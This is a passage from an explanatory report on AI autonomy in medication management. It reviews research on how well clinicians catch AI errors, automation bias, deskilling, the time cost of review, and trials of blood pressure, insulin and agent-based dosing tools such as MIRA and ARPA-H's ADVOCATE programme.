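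AI can also make existing staff more productive without replacing their judgment. One of Utah's new pilots uses AI for intake and to help develop treatment plans, so that a few remote physical therapists can treat more women recovering from childbirth. Shawn Martin, who heads the American Academy of Family Physicians, said in the *Washington Examiner* article "Will AI destroy or enhance healthcare?" that AI agents could let doctors see more patients. Patients can also do some of the work themselves. In TASMIN-SR, a randomised trial, people who monitored their blood pressure at home and adjusted their own drugs lowered it more than people in usual care.

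Supporters of autonomous AI can reply that new doctors take years to train, while patients with high blood pressure need treatment now. This is a good reason to start using AI before the new staff arrive, but a weaker one to stop training them. A hospital that relied on AI to avoid hiring would also find it harder to take back control if the tool failed.

### Whether savings shape the argument

Nearly everyone making this case stands to gain from it. Developers want customers, insurers want lower bills, and hospital executives need to balance their budgets. NYU, for example, built its own assistant, and more than half the estimated cost of its cardiology monitoring programme was a nurse practitioner's time reviewing data. Advocates could sincerely believe that patients will benefit and still accept weak evidence too readily. Downing advises patients to ask who an AI company's client is, because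 a prescription renewal service that also sells to insurers might aim to reduce spending on drugs.

Their interests do not make the premises false. Most Americans with high blood pressure have it uncontrolled whether or not anyone profits from treating them, and doctors who oppose autonomous AI also have incomes to protect. The conflict of interest is a reason to have outsiders evaluate the tools, which Utah now requires in its newest renewal pilot. Hospitals could also publish what happens to the hours they save, which would show whether nurses get more time for complex care, such as calling patients who feel faint, as Mann predicts, or lose their jobs.

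### Which evidence would settle it

Studies can test seven of the argument's eight premises. The other, that care without a clinician is acceptable whenever it improves on current care, is a value judgment that no study can prove.

| Later question | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| Do clinicians catch the AI's errors? | Approving each change adds too little safety to justify the wait (6) |
| How safely can AI adjust medication? | Guidelines and home readings are enough for AI to choose a safe dose (1 and 4) |
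| Can escalation and spot checks replace full review? | The AI will recognise the cases that need a person (5) |
| Does less supervision give patients more care? | Waiting for scarce clinicians is what delays treatment (2 and 3) |
| Who permits, pays for and answers for unsupervised care? | Regulators will allow it, and somebody will pay and accept responsibility (7) |

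## Do clinicians catch the AI's errors when they review its work?

Clinicians who check an AI's work catch some of its errors but miss many, and they sometimes change a correct output to a wrong one. How often they do each matters to all three views on supervision. Requiring approval may be worth the wait and the clinician's time if it stops most errors. If it stops few, a hospital could improve the review or spend that time on something else.

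Researchers have mostly studied whether clinicians catch AI errors in patient messages, diagnoses and scans. Checking a dose against a written protocol is easier than checking a diagnosis, so these studies may underestimate how well clinicians would catch errors in changes to blood pressure medication.

### Why reviewers miss errors

An AI might recommend raising a patient's amlodipine from 2.5 to 5 mg when a message from last week mentions dizziness. A clinician choosing the dose from scratch would probably look through the chart first, but one who sees the recommendation first already has a plausible answer and may not look further. Much automation bias happens this way, when clinicians accept a recommendation instead of doing the search that would have found the problem.

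Improving an AI can also make clinicians less likely to catch its remaining errors. Biro and Ratwani explain in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that people monitor automated systems less well as the systems become more reliable. After 200 sound recommendations, a clinician has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Pilots went through a similar change in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots turned them from operators into monitors. According to AHRQ, pilots missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost some of their manual skill. Aviation reduced these problems through research, redesign and training, so they are not inevitable.

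Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 electronic messages a day from patients, and overworked people are more prone to automation bias. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A clinician can check a dose against a table in seconds, but checking whether a draft reply has overlooked a symptom requires rereading the patient's message and perhaps the chart.

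### Draft replies with errors in them

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice, and one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

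Doctors reviewing AI-drafted patient portal messages missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the message but left the mistake in. A hospital can't assume that clinicians are checking the medical content just because they edit most drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

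The experiment can't show how many doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply, because all of them saw the drafts. The patients were also fictional, while a doctor in a real clinic might remember that the child has diabetes. But real drafts may contain errors less often than four in 18, which would give doctors less reason to stay alert.

The error in the ketoacidosis draft is an omission, which is particularly hard to catch because everything in the draft about stomach viruses may be true. Omissions were also the most common error when Biro and Ratwani tested AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations. In a one-day simulation, two scribes produced 44 draft notes, 31 of which contained errors. The two physicians in the test needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

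### Faulty advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 to measure the effect of bad AI advice. The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors and gave the other half good advice for comparison.

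Doctors given only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the three cases with faulty advice was about 28 points.

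All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not fully protect them from the AI's errors, but it may have helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have read the planted errors. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

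Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

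An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, they detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A nurse might likewise look less carefully at readings that an AI has not marked as worrying.

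There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying the AI's assessments. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

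### When the reviewer overrules a correct AI

A reviewer can also do harm by disagreeing with an AI that is right. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), this happened often enough to cancel the benefit of review. The researchers asked 48 German-speaking participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They called all the participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and 0% in the last ten.

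In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how often they caught its wrong ones.

Participants were more accurate than the AI once it deteriorated, but their accuracy still fell to 58% in the last block. Guessing between the two options would have given 50% there, and rejecting everything the AI said would have given 100%. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline, although 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, which may help explain why they didn't overrule it more often.

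A trial of 50 American physicians, which Sánchez also reviews, gives some support to the idea that doctors can worsen AI's performance. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit from GPT-4, but they may have prompted it poorly or dismissed its correct suggestions.

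Doctors and AI work well together on some tasks. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily inspect a suspicious spot that the AI has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. If that is right, a dosing tool could make review easier by showing the readings, the latest blood tests and the protocol rule beside its recommendation.

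### Ways to improve review

Requiring clinicians to form their own opinion before they see the AI's may not make them more accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by asking half of their participants to classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, and it did not improve accuracy overall. In the final block, these participants scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. However, the sound and the picture of each recording stopped matching in that block, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

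Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating generated by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

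The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which one helped. It is easier to see how the case ratings would help, since physicians can use them to decide what to check more closely. They would help less with an error that all three models made.

Other measures have a mixed record. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used an AI with a built-in bias. Showing them which parts of the image the AI had relied on made no significant difference. The paper also describes systems that withhold some recommendations to reduce automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but the participants were not medical experts. Biro and Ratwani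 propose highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as drug names. This could help a doctor notice a misspelled drug name, but not a diagnosis missing from the draft.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Even a careful reviewer needs to know how to do the task. If clinicians stop choosing doses themselves, they may become worse at recognising a bad dose. The best-known evidence for such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen.

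In a 2025 paper in *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. They looked at 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

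Zhou (2025) cautions in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall, but a fall of that size is still worrying if it did.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI. Their rate afterwards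 was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their initial rate.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the trials measured slightly different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. If so, doctors might still perform worse immediately after an AI failure, but they could regain their skills if a hospital planned to return a dosing tool to clinician approval for a few weeks. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill among them.

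### What review costs

Studies of AI-drafted replies give the clearest measurements of how long review takes. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 messages from 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital that used GPT-4 to write drafts. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but often deleted most of it. The times in the table are medians, so they do not add up exactly.

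| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Kept at least a tenth of the draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Started from the draft but kept less | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

A useful draft saved 14 seconds of writing and added 19 seconds of reading, so the total time barely changed. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages they used drafts for may have differed in difficulty from the others. The extra 19 seconds is about enough to read a 50-word draft, though some clinicians may have checked the facts while editing.

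American studies found a similar trade-off. At UC San Diego, physicians using AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*). A Stanford study also found no time savings, but clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*). At NYU, drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds a message, or 7%, though the effort of reviewing them could offset this gain (NYU Tandon, *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*).

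*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI drafts and found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI drafts with clinicians' replies. Researchers used it in a study of 146,000 conversations at a rural health system. The comparison can estimate how much a doctor would need to rewrite, but this is an incomplete measure of the burden because it leaves out the time doctors spend checking drafts they don't change.

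The studies of drafts compare AI drafts reviewed by a clinician with text that clinicians write unaided. Hospitals deciding whether to stop requiring clinician approval need studies that compare AI drafts with and without review.

### A formula for when review helps

A formula can extend the earlier example of a doctor reviewing an AI's 10,000 decisions to other error rates. Call the AI's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches *c*, and the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns *r*. The error rate after review is then:

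*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

The errors that remain after review consist of the AI errors that the reviewer misses and the new errors that the reviewer introduces. The table shows both for 10,000 dose recommendations. All the rates are illustrative, because no study has measured them for a blood pressure tool.

| AI error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overturned (*r*) | Errors without review | AI errors left | New errors | Errors after review |
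|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 1.5% | 200 | 80 | 147 | 227 (2.27%) |
| 5% | 60% | 1.5% | 500 | 200 | 143 | 343 (3.43%) |
| 5% | One third | 1.5% | 500 | 333 | 143 | 476 (4.76%) |

The same reviewer increases the total number of errors when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and reduces it when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *r*/(*r* + *c*), which is about 2.4% for this reviewer. If the reviewer catches only a third of errors, roughly the share that doctors caught in Biro's experiment, the threshold rises to about 4.3%.

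The formula can also be used to estimate how much clinician time it takes to prevent one error. At one minute each, 10,000 approvals take about 167 hours. In the second row, this review prevents 157 errors, or roughly one per hour. In the third row, it prevents 24, or about one every seven hours. A hospital could reasonably spend an hour of a clinician's time to prevent a dangerous dosing error, but perhaps not seven hours to prevent a harmless one.

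Like the earlier example, the formula doesn't account for severity. In the first row, the reviewer catches 120 errors and introduces 147. If the caught errors are on average at least 23% more harmful than the new ones, review does more good than harm even though the total number of errors rises. This seems quite likely for blood pressure, because wrongly refusing a dose increase usually leaves the patient on the old dose for a few more weeks, while correctly refusing one might prevent a fall.

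The formula also treats the three numbers as independent, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If the reviewer in the first row caught only 30% of errors, the total would rise to 287. Errors can also come in clusters. A faulty software update might produce 100 bad recommendations in a day, and a reviewer who notices the pattern and reports it prevents many errors beyond the ones they see themselves.

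A hospital can estimate how often its own clinicians catch the AI's errors if it keeps the right records. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often a correct decision became incorrect as well as how often an incorrect one was corrected. Someone still has to determine which decisions were correct, because agreement rates like those from Utah don't show this.

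### What weak review means for each view

People who want a clinician to approve every action can take these results as a reason to improve the approval process. They can fairly point out that most of the experiments removed a clinician's main advantage, knowing the patient. But they can no longer treat a signature as proof that patients are protected, especially when the signer would be blamed for an error they had little chance of noticing. The most promising improvement, a rating for each case, could also weaken the argument for approving every action, because if the ratings reliably identify the doubtful cases, a hospital could send only those to a clinician.

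That would support the argument for supervising the system. The heart-sound experiment, in which few participants noticed that the AI had deteriorated, also supports it. But supervising the system relies on reviewers too. The safety case for the dosing tool used several months of clinician approval as evidence that the tool was ready to act alone. If clinicians catch only a third of errors, ten corrections in that period imply about 30 errors, and a committee that counted only ten would approve the tool too easily.

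The results support Mann and Testa's claim that approving each dose change adds too little safety to justify the wait if the AI is already very accurate at adjusting doses, but they do not show that it is. Even the inattentive, overtrusting reviewers in the heart-sound experiment got 58% of the answers right when the AI was wrong every time. Without a reviewer or some other safeguard, all of the AI's wrong answers would have gone through.

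## How safely can AI adjust medication?

Removing the reviewer is safe only if the AI's own doses are good enough. There is fairly strong evidence that software can set insulin doses without anyone approving each one. For blood pressure drugs, Mann and Testa's main example, the best evidence comes from patients and pharmacists following written rules. No published randomised trial has yet tested an AI that changes these drugs by itself.

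### The steps in a dose change

Suppose the patient with readings around 150 over 95 takes 2.5 mg of amlodipine a day. Before raising the dose, a clinician or an AI has to work through a titration protocol like this one:

| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Collect enough valid readings | Measurement, if the patient uses the cuff properly |
| Average them | Arithmetic |
| Compare the average with the target | Arithmetic, once a clinician has chosen the target |
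| Check kidney function and potassium, for drugs that affect them | Blood tests, with judgment when a result is borderline |
| Ask about side effects | The patient's account |
| Ask whether the patient is taking the tablets | The patient's account, plus pharmacy records |
| Choose the next dose or drug | The protocol, with judgment when it allows several options |
| Measure again a few weeks later | Measurement |

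Testa is right that most of these steps use objective data. But the data can be wrong, and the evidence that a higher dose would do harm, and why, often comes from the patient's account.

Home monitoring gives a dosing tool many more blood pressure readings than a clinic visit would. In TASMINH4, a British trial in which family doctors used home readings to adjust drugs, patients took two readings every morning and evening for one week a month, or 28 a month. After a year, they had lower blood pressure than patients in usual care, according to *Efficacy of self-monitored blood pressure, with or without telemonitoring*. The trial excluded people with atrial fibrillation, as *The importance of experience* notes. This irregular heartbeat makes automatic cuffs less reliable, so a dosing tool would need a record of which patients have it.

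The tool would also need a way to confirm that each blood pressure reading came from the patient. If a patient's ten readings average 128 and a spouse adds two of their own at 160, the average rises to 133. A tool with a target of 130 would then raise the dose of a patient who had already reached the target.

Newer devices could make this problem worse. PHTI counts the FDA's clearance of a cuffless monitor in July 2025 as progress towards more autonomous care, because such devices collect readings continuously. However, *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Health for Hypertension* describes a study of 31 adults in which one cuffless wearable's upper readings could be about 30 points above or below a standard monitor's, enough to make 150 look like 120.

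Amlodipine doesn't require blood tests, but lisinopril does because it can raise potassium and reduce kidney function. Someone has to order the test, and the patient has to have it. The results are objective, but interpreting them can take judgment. Doctors often accept a small fall in kidney function after a patient starts lisinopril, but the same fall would worry them if the patient had been vomiting for three days.

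Missed tablets are a more common problem. Suppose the patient takes the 2.5 mg tablet only every other day, an average of 1.25 mg a day. The readings stay high, so the tool raises the dose to 5 mg. If the patient then starts taking every tablet because of the tool's reminders, the actual dose quadruples, even though the prescribed dose rose by only the one step the protocol allowed.

### Patients who adjust their own drugs

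In the closest test of a blood pressure protocol without case-by-case approval, patients rather than AI adjusted the drugs. *Effect of self-monitoring and medication self-titration on systolic blood pressure* (McManus, Mant and colleagues, 2014) reports the TASMIN-SR trial, which compared 276 British patients who adjusted their own drugs with 276 in usual care. All of them had high blood pressure and a history of stroke, heart disease, diabetes or kidney disease.

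Patients in the first group had two or three training sessions of about an hour each, then agreed a three-step plan with their GP, who chose the drug or dose for each step. They measured their blood pressure every morning for the first week of each month. If at least four readings were above the home target of 120 over 75 in two consecutive months, they moved to the next step and sent a form to the GP, who issued the prescription without an appointment. They had to contact the practice if an upper reading stayed above 180 or below 100. The GP decided which blood tests to do (O'Brien, Bray and colleagues, 2013, *Targets and self-management for the control of blood pressure*).

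After a year, the upper blood pressure reading averaged 128 mmHg in the self-adjusting group and 138 mmHg in the usual-care group, a difference of 9.2 mmHg after allowing for differences at the start. The researchers found no excess of adverse events. Some of the gain may have come from the self-adjusting group's low target, because GPs treating the usual-care group could choose their own targets.

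A similar trial in Valencia, Spain, was less encouraging. *Home Blood Pressure Self-monitoring plus Self-titration of Antihypertensive Medication* reports that, among 312 patients, those who adjusted their own drugs had systolic blood pressure 2.9 mmHg lower after a year than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.9 mmHg lower to 0.1 mmHg higher, so the result is compatible with no benefit. At two years, the difference was 3.4 mmHg among the 219 patients with readings, and the groups had similar rates of adverse events, according to a summary by epocrates.

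The British patients sometimes skipped drug changes that their plan called for. Schwartz, Seyed-Safi and colleagues (2018), in *Do Patients Actually Do What We Ask?*, compared the readings stored in patients' monitors with what the patients did next. The 166 who kept adjusting their drugs for the full year made 475 of the 683 changes the plan called for. They gave reasons, including side effects and borderline readings, for about half of the changes they skipped.

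A tool following the same plan would have recommended all 683 changes. Some of the 208 that patients didn't make would have helped, since patients who made every recommended change ended the year with lower blood pressure than those who made none. But skipping an increase in medication because the last one caused dizziness is a sensible medical decision, and a tool would need to check for dizziness and interpret the patient's answer correctly to do the same.

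Software should do better than patients at responding to dangerous readings. According to their medical records, only seven of the 19 patients with very low readings and 17 of the 32 with very high readings contacted a health professional about them. A connected tool could alert a nurse immediately, if one was available to respond.

TASMIN-SR was too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of 276 patients had a particular serious injury, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.1% a year. The participants were also unusual. The researchers invited 7,411 people and randomised 555, after excluding anyone who took more than three blood pressure drugs or whose blood pressure dropped sharply on standing. Of those who declined and gave a reason, 36% did not want to change their own medication.

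The trial also complicates Testa's complaint about waiting. Patients did not need an appointment for each of the three steps, but using all three still took at least eight months. The protocol was cautious and required two months of high readings before every change, so an AI following it would be just as slow.

### Pharmacists following an algorithm

A pilot at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was much faster, although a pharmacist still signed every new prescription. Patients sent blood pressure readings from home, and software averaged them and identified the next step in an algorithm adapted by the hospital's specialists. A nurse practitioner and a pharmacist were responsible for the dose changes. Trained navigators coached the patients but did not run the algorithm during the pilot, according to the AMA's *How home monitoring and patient coaches led to 91% BP control*.

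In the pilot, 81% of patients reached the blood pressure target of 135/85. Among those who measured their blood pressure every week as asked, 91% reached it, in an average of seven weeks. People who measure every week are probably also better at taking their tablets, which would inflate the 91%, and the pilot had no control group. Even so, seven weeks is much shorter than the six to nine months that Testa described, so requiring a signature need not cause much delay if someone is ready to sign.

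The University of California built a standard drug algorithm into care across its health system, covering about 90,000 patients. The share with controlled blood pressure rose from 68.5% to nearly 74%, or almost 5,000 more people, according to ReachMD's *UC Systemwide Hypertension Program* (2026). Other changes over the same period could explain some of the rise.

An autonomous tool has to do better than pharmacist-led and team-based care. Ramlawi, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Hypertension Management* that researchers should compare AI with both.

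### AI that recommends a dose to a clinician

Trials of software that advises clinicians on blood pressure drugs have had modest results. In an older trial of 2,111 patients at 14 practices, such software raised guideline-based prescribing from 5% to 7%, but blood pressure control was no better after 18 months. The 2025 hypertension review, which describes this trial, suggests that advising clinicians may not be enough without monitoring or support for patients.

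A more recent trial at the University of California, San Francisco, ARTERY Outcomes, tested software closer to the tool Testa has in mind. The software, optima4BP, combined home data with the patient's health record. Every five to eight weeks, it sent the doctor a recommendation if the treatment needed to change. The doctor could accept or decline the recommendation, so the software was at Level 2 on the prescribing ladder.

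The grant application for *ARTERY Outcomes* described a trial of 300 patients with 12 months of follow-up. The trial enrolled 164, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Tailored Drug Titration Using Artificial Intelligence*, and finished on 27 June 2023, according to Tundra Space's *Tailored Drug Titration Using Artificial Intelligence*. More than three years later, the registry entry shows no results. Trials go unpublished for many reasons, including lack of money, so the missing results don't mean that the software failed. But the trial can't count as evidence for the software until the results are public.

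The 2025 review found only one other AI dosing system, CURATE.AI, that had reached a randomised trial in hypertension. CURATE.AI uses a few measurements to work out how an individual responds to different doses. Its developers had published the protocol for a pilot but not the full results.

Language models have mostly been used for tasks other than adjusting medication. Ramlawi and colleagues judged in April 2026 that the use of these models in managing hypertension was still largely theoretical. The largest study followed 5,136 users of Megi, a chatbot that reminds people to measure their blood pressure and take their tablets, and gives lifestyle advice. The study, *Evaluating the Clinical Effectiveness and Patient Experience of a Large Language Model-Based Digital Tool* (Jelic, Sesto and colleagues, 2025), found that users' blood pressure fell, especially if it was high at the start.

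Megi's study had no control group, and blood pressure would probably have fallen among people with high first readings even if the chatbot had no effect. Blood pressure varies from week to week, so people whose readings were unusually high in the first fortnight will tend to have lower ones later. The study is better evidence that people will use such a tool, since 48% were still reporting readings after a year.

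### Software that sets insulin doses

Diabetes care has gone further. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant on a smart speaker. It asked for their blood sugar readings and told them how much long-acting insulin to take, following a protocol a clinician had chosen. Another 16 adults had standard care.

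In an eight-week trial of 32 people, the median time to reach the right insulin dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days without it. Blood sugar came under control in 13 of the 16 people who used the assistant and 4 of the 16 who didn't. This is a large difference for such a small trial, though the assistant also reminded people to take their insulin, which could account for some of it. Sixteen people are far too few to show how often the assistant would cause dangerously low blood sugar.

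The trial ran in 2021 and 2022, before language models like those behind today's chatbots were widely used, and the assistant followed fixed rules. UpDoc, the insulin tool described earlier, does much the same job. Both are at Level 3, because the patient gets a new dose without a clinician approving it first.

Automated insulin pumps are the best-established example of dosing at this level. A pump reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and adjusts the insulin it delivers, using settings the clinician and patient have agreed on. With most systems, patients still have to enter their meals. The FDA approved the first of these pumps in 2016.

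In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested an automated insulin pump in a trial of 168 people. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% for people using the automated pump and stayed at 59% for the comparison group. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person using the automated pump developed diabetic ketoacidosis.

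Insulin pumps show that software can sometimes be allowed to change a dose without a clinician's approval. Insulin is a dangerous drug, and no clinic could approve a change every five minutes. But a pump can detect the effect of its last adjustment within the hour and cut the insulin if glucose starts to fall. The blood pressure drug amlodipine takes days to build up and days to wear off, and a home cuff cannot measure potassium or detect that the patient felt faint. An AI adjusting blood pressure drugs would therefore get much slower and less complete feedback, and would have fewer chances to correct a mistake before it hurt someone.

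### An agent that prescribes in simulation

MIRA, the AI agent mentioned earlier for its diagnostic accuracy, handles a whole emergency visit rather than the one kind of decision a pump makes. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built it to work inside a simulated health record and tested it on 574 real cases from a Boston hospital. MIRA questioned a second AI that played the patient and answered from the documented history. It could then order tests, make a diagnosis, prescribe drugs and arrange surgery or admission. The test results came from the patient's real record.

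MIRA made the correct diagnosis in 88.9% of the cases, which covered eight conditions. Its accuracy ranged from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. In the comparison with physicians mentioned earlier, doctors had the same simulated patients and tools as MIRA. MIRA outscored four board-certified physicians by almost ten percentage points. A second group, mostly residents, scored 71.1%.

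The safety findings matter more here, but they come from a much smaller sample. A board-certified physician reviewed MIRA's treatment of 56 patients without knowing whether the AI or a doctor was responsible. The physician found no serious drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidney function. Three patients had duplicate or overlapping treatments, all of which the physician considered clinically reasonable. However, a review of only 56 patients could have missed a dangerous error that affects one in 20.

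MIRA wrote 468 prescriptions for those patients, and 11 (about 2.4%) had the wrong numerical dose. At that rate, a programme making 300 dose changes a week would get about seven wrong. The 2.4% rate is also roughly the break-even point for the more careful reviewer in the previous section's example. Adjusting one drug by a fixed rule should be easier than writing a full set of hospital prescriptions, so a dosing tool might do considerably better.

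MIRA's simulated patients never took a tablet, felt dizzy or came back with a new blood test, so the study could not measure whether the treatment helped or harmed them. Their answers were also unusually consistent, staying the same 99.4% of the time when the researchers rephrased a question. Real patients forget which tablets they take, and some say they take them all because they are embarrassed to admit they don't.

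The researchers also removed 26 cases whose records lacked information needed for the diagnosis. That was reasonable for a fair test, but an AI in a real hospital would have to recognise such cases and ask for help. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the language model might have seen the hospital's data in training, which would inflate the results. They expect early real-world use to involve narrow tasks, such as checking a patient's home medication, under explicit physician review.

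*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of MIRA with three different language models on 546 admissions, leaving out any whose history gave away the diagnosis. Overall accuracy was between 86.1% and 91.7%, but for pneumonia it was between 37% and 53%. There were only 21 pneumonia cases, and the conditions and models differed from the original test, so it is hard to say why the figure was lower. The result does suggest that an agent with good average accuracy can still be unsafe to act alone on a particular condition.

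Bao and colleagues also tested their own agent, Decision2Care, which gives a probability for every option at each step instead of a written explanation. Reviewers judged that its drug orders followed guidelines more often than the care patients actually received on their first day. The probabilities would make a bad prescription easier to investigate. However, this study also used old patient records, so no patient was treated on the agent's orders.

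### What ADVOCATE is building

ADVOCATE is the most ambitious attempt to move from simulation to patients. It is a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds high-risk medical research, and aims to produce the first FDA-authorised AI agent for heart disease. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, the agents would adjust medications, appointments, diet and exercise autonomously. TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push* reported that the programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, wants them to do everything "a clinician can do over the phone".

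ARPA-H announced the teams on 9 September 2026, with a budget of $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each build an agent for patients with heart failure. Stanford University will build a second AI to monitor those agents for unsafe recommendations. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in health systems, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. The teams building agents for patients must apply to the FDA within 24 months, by about September 2028.

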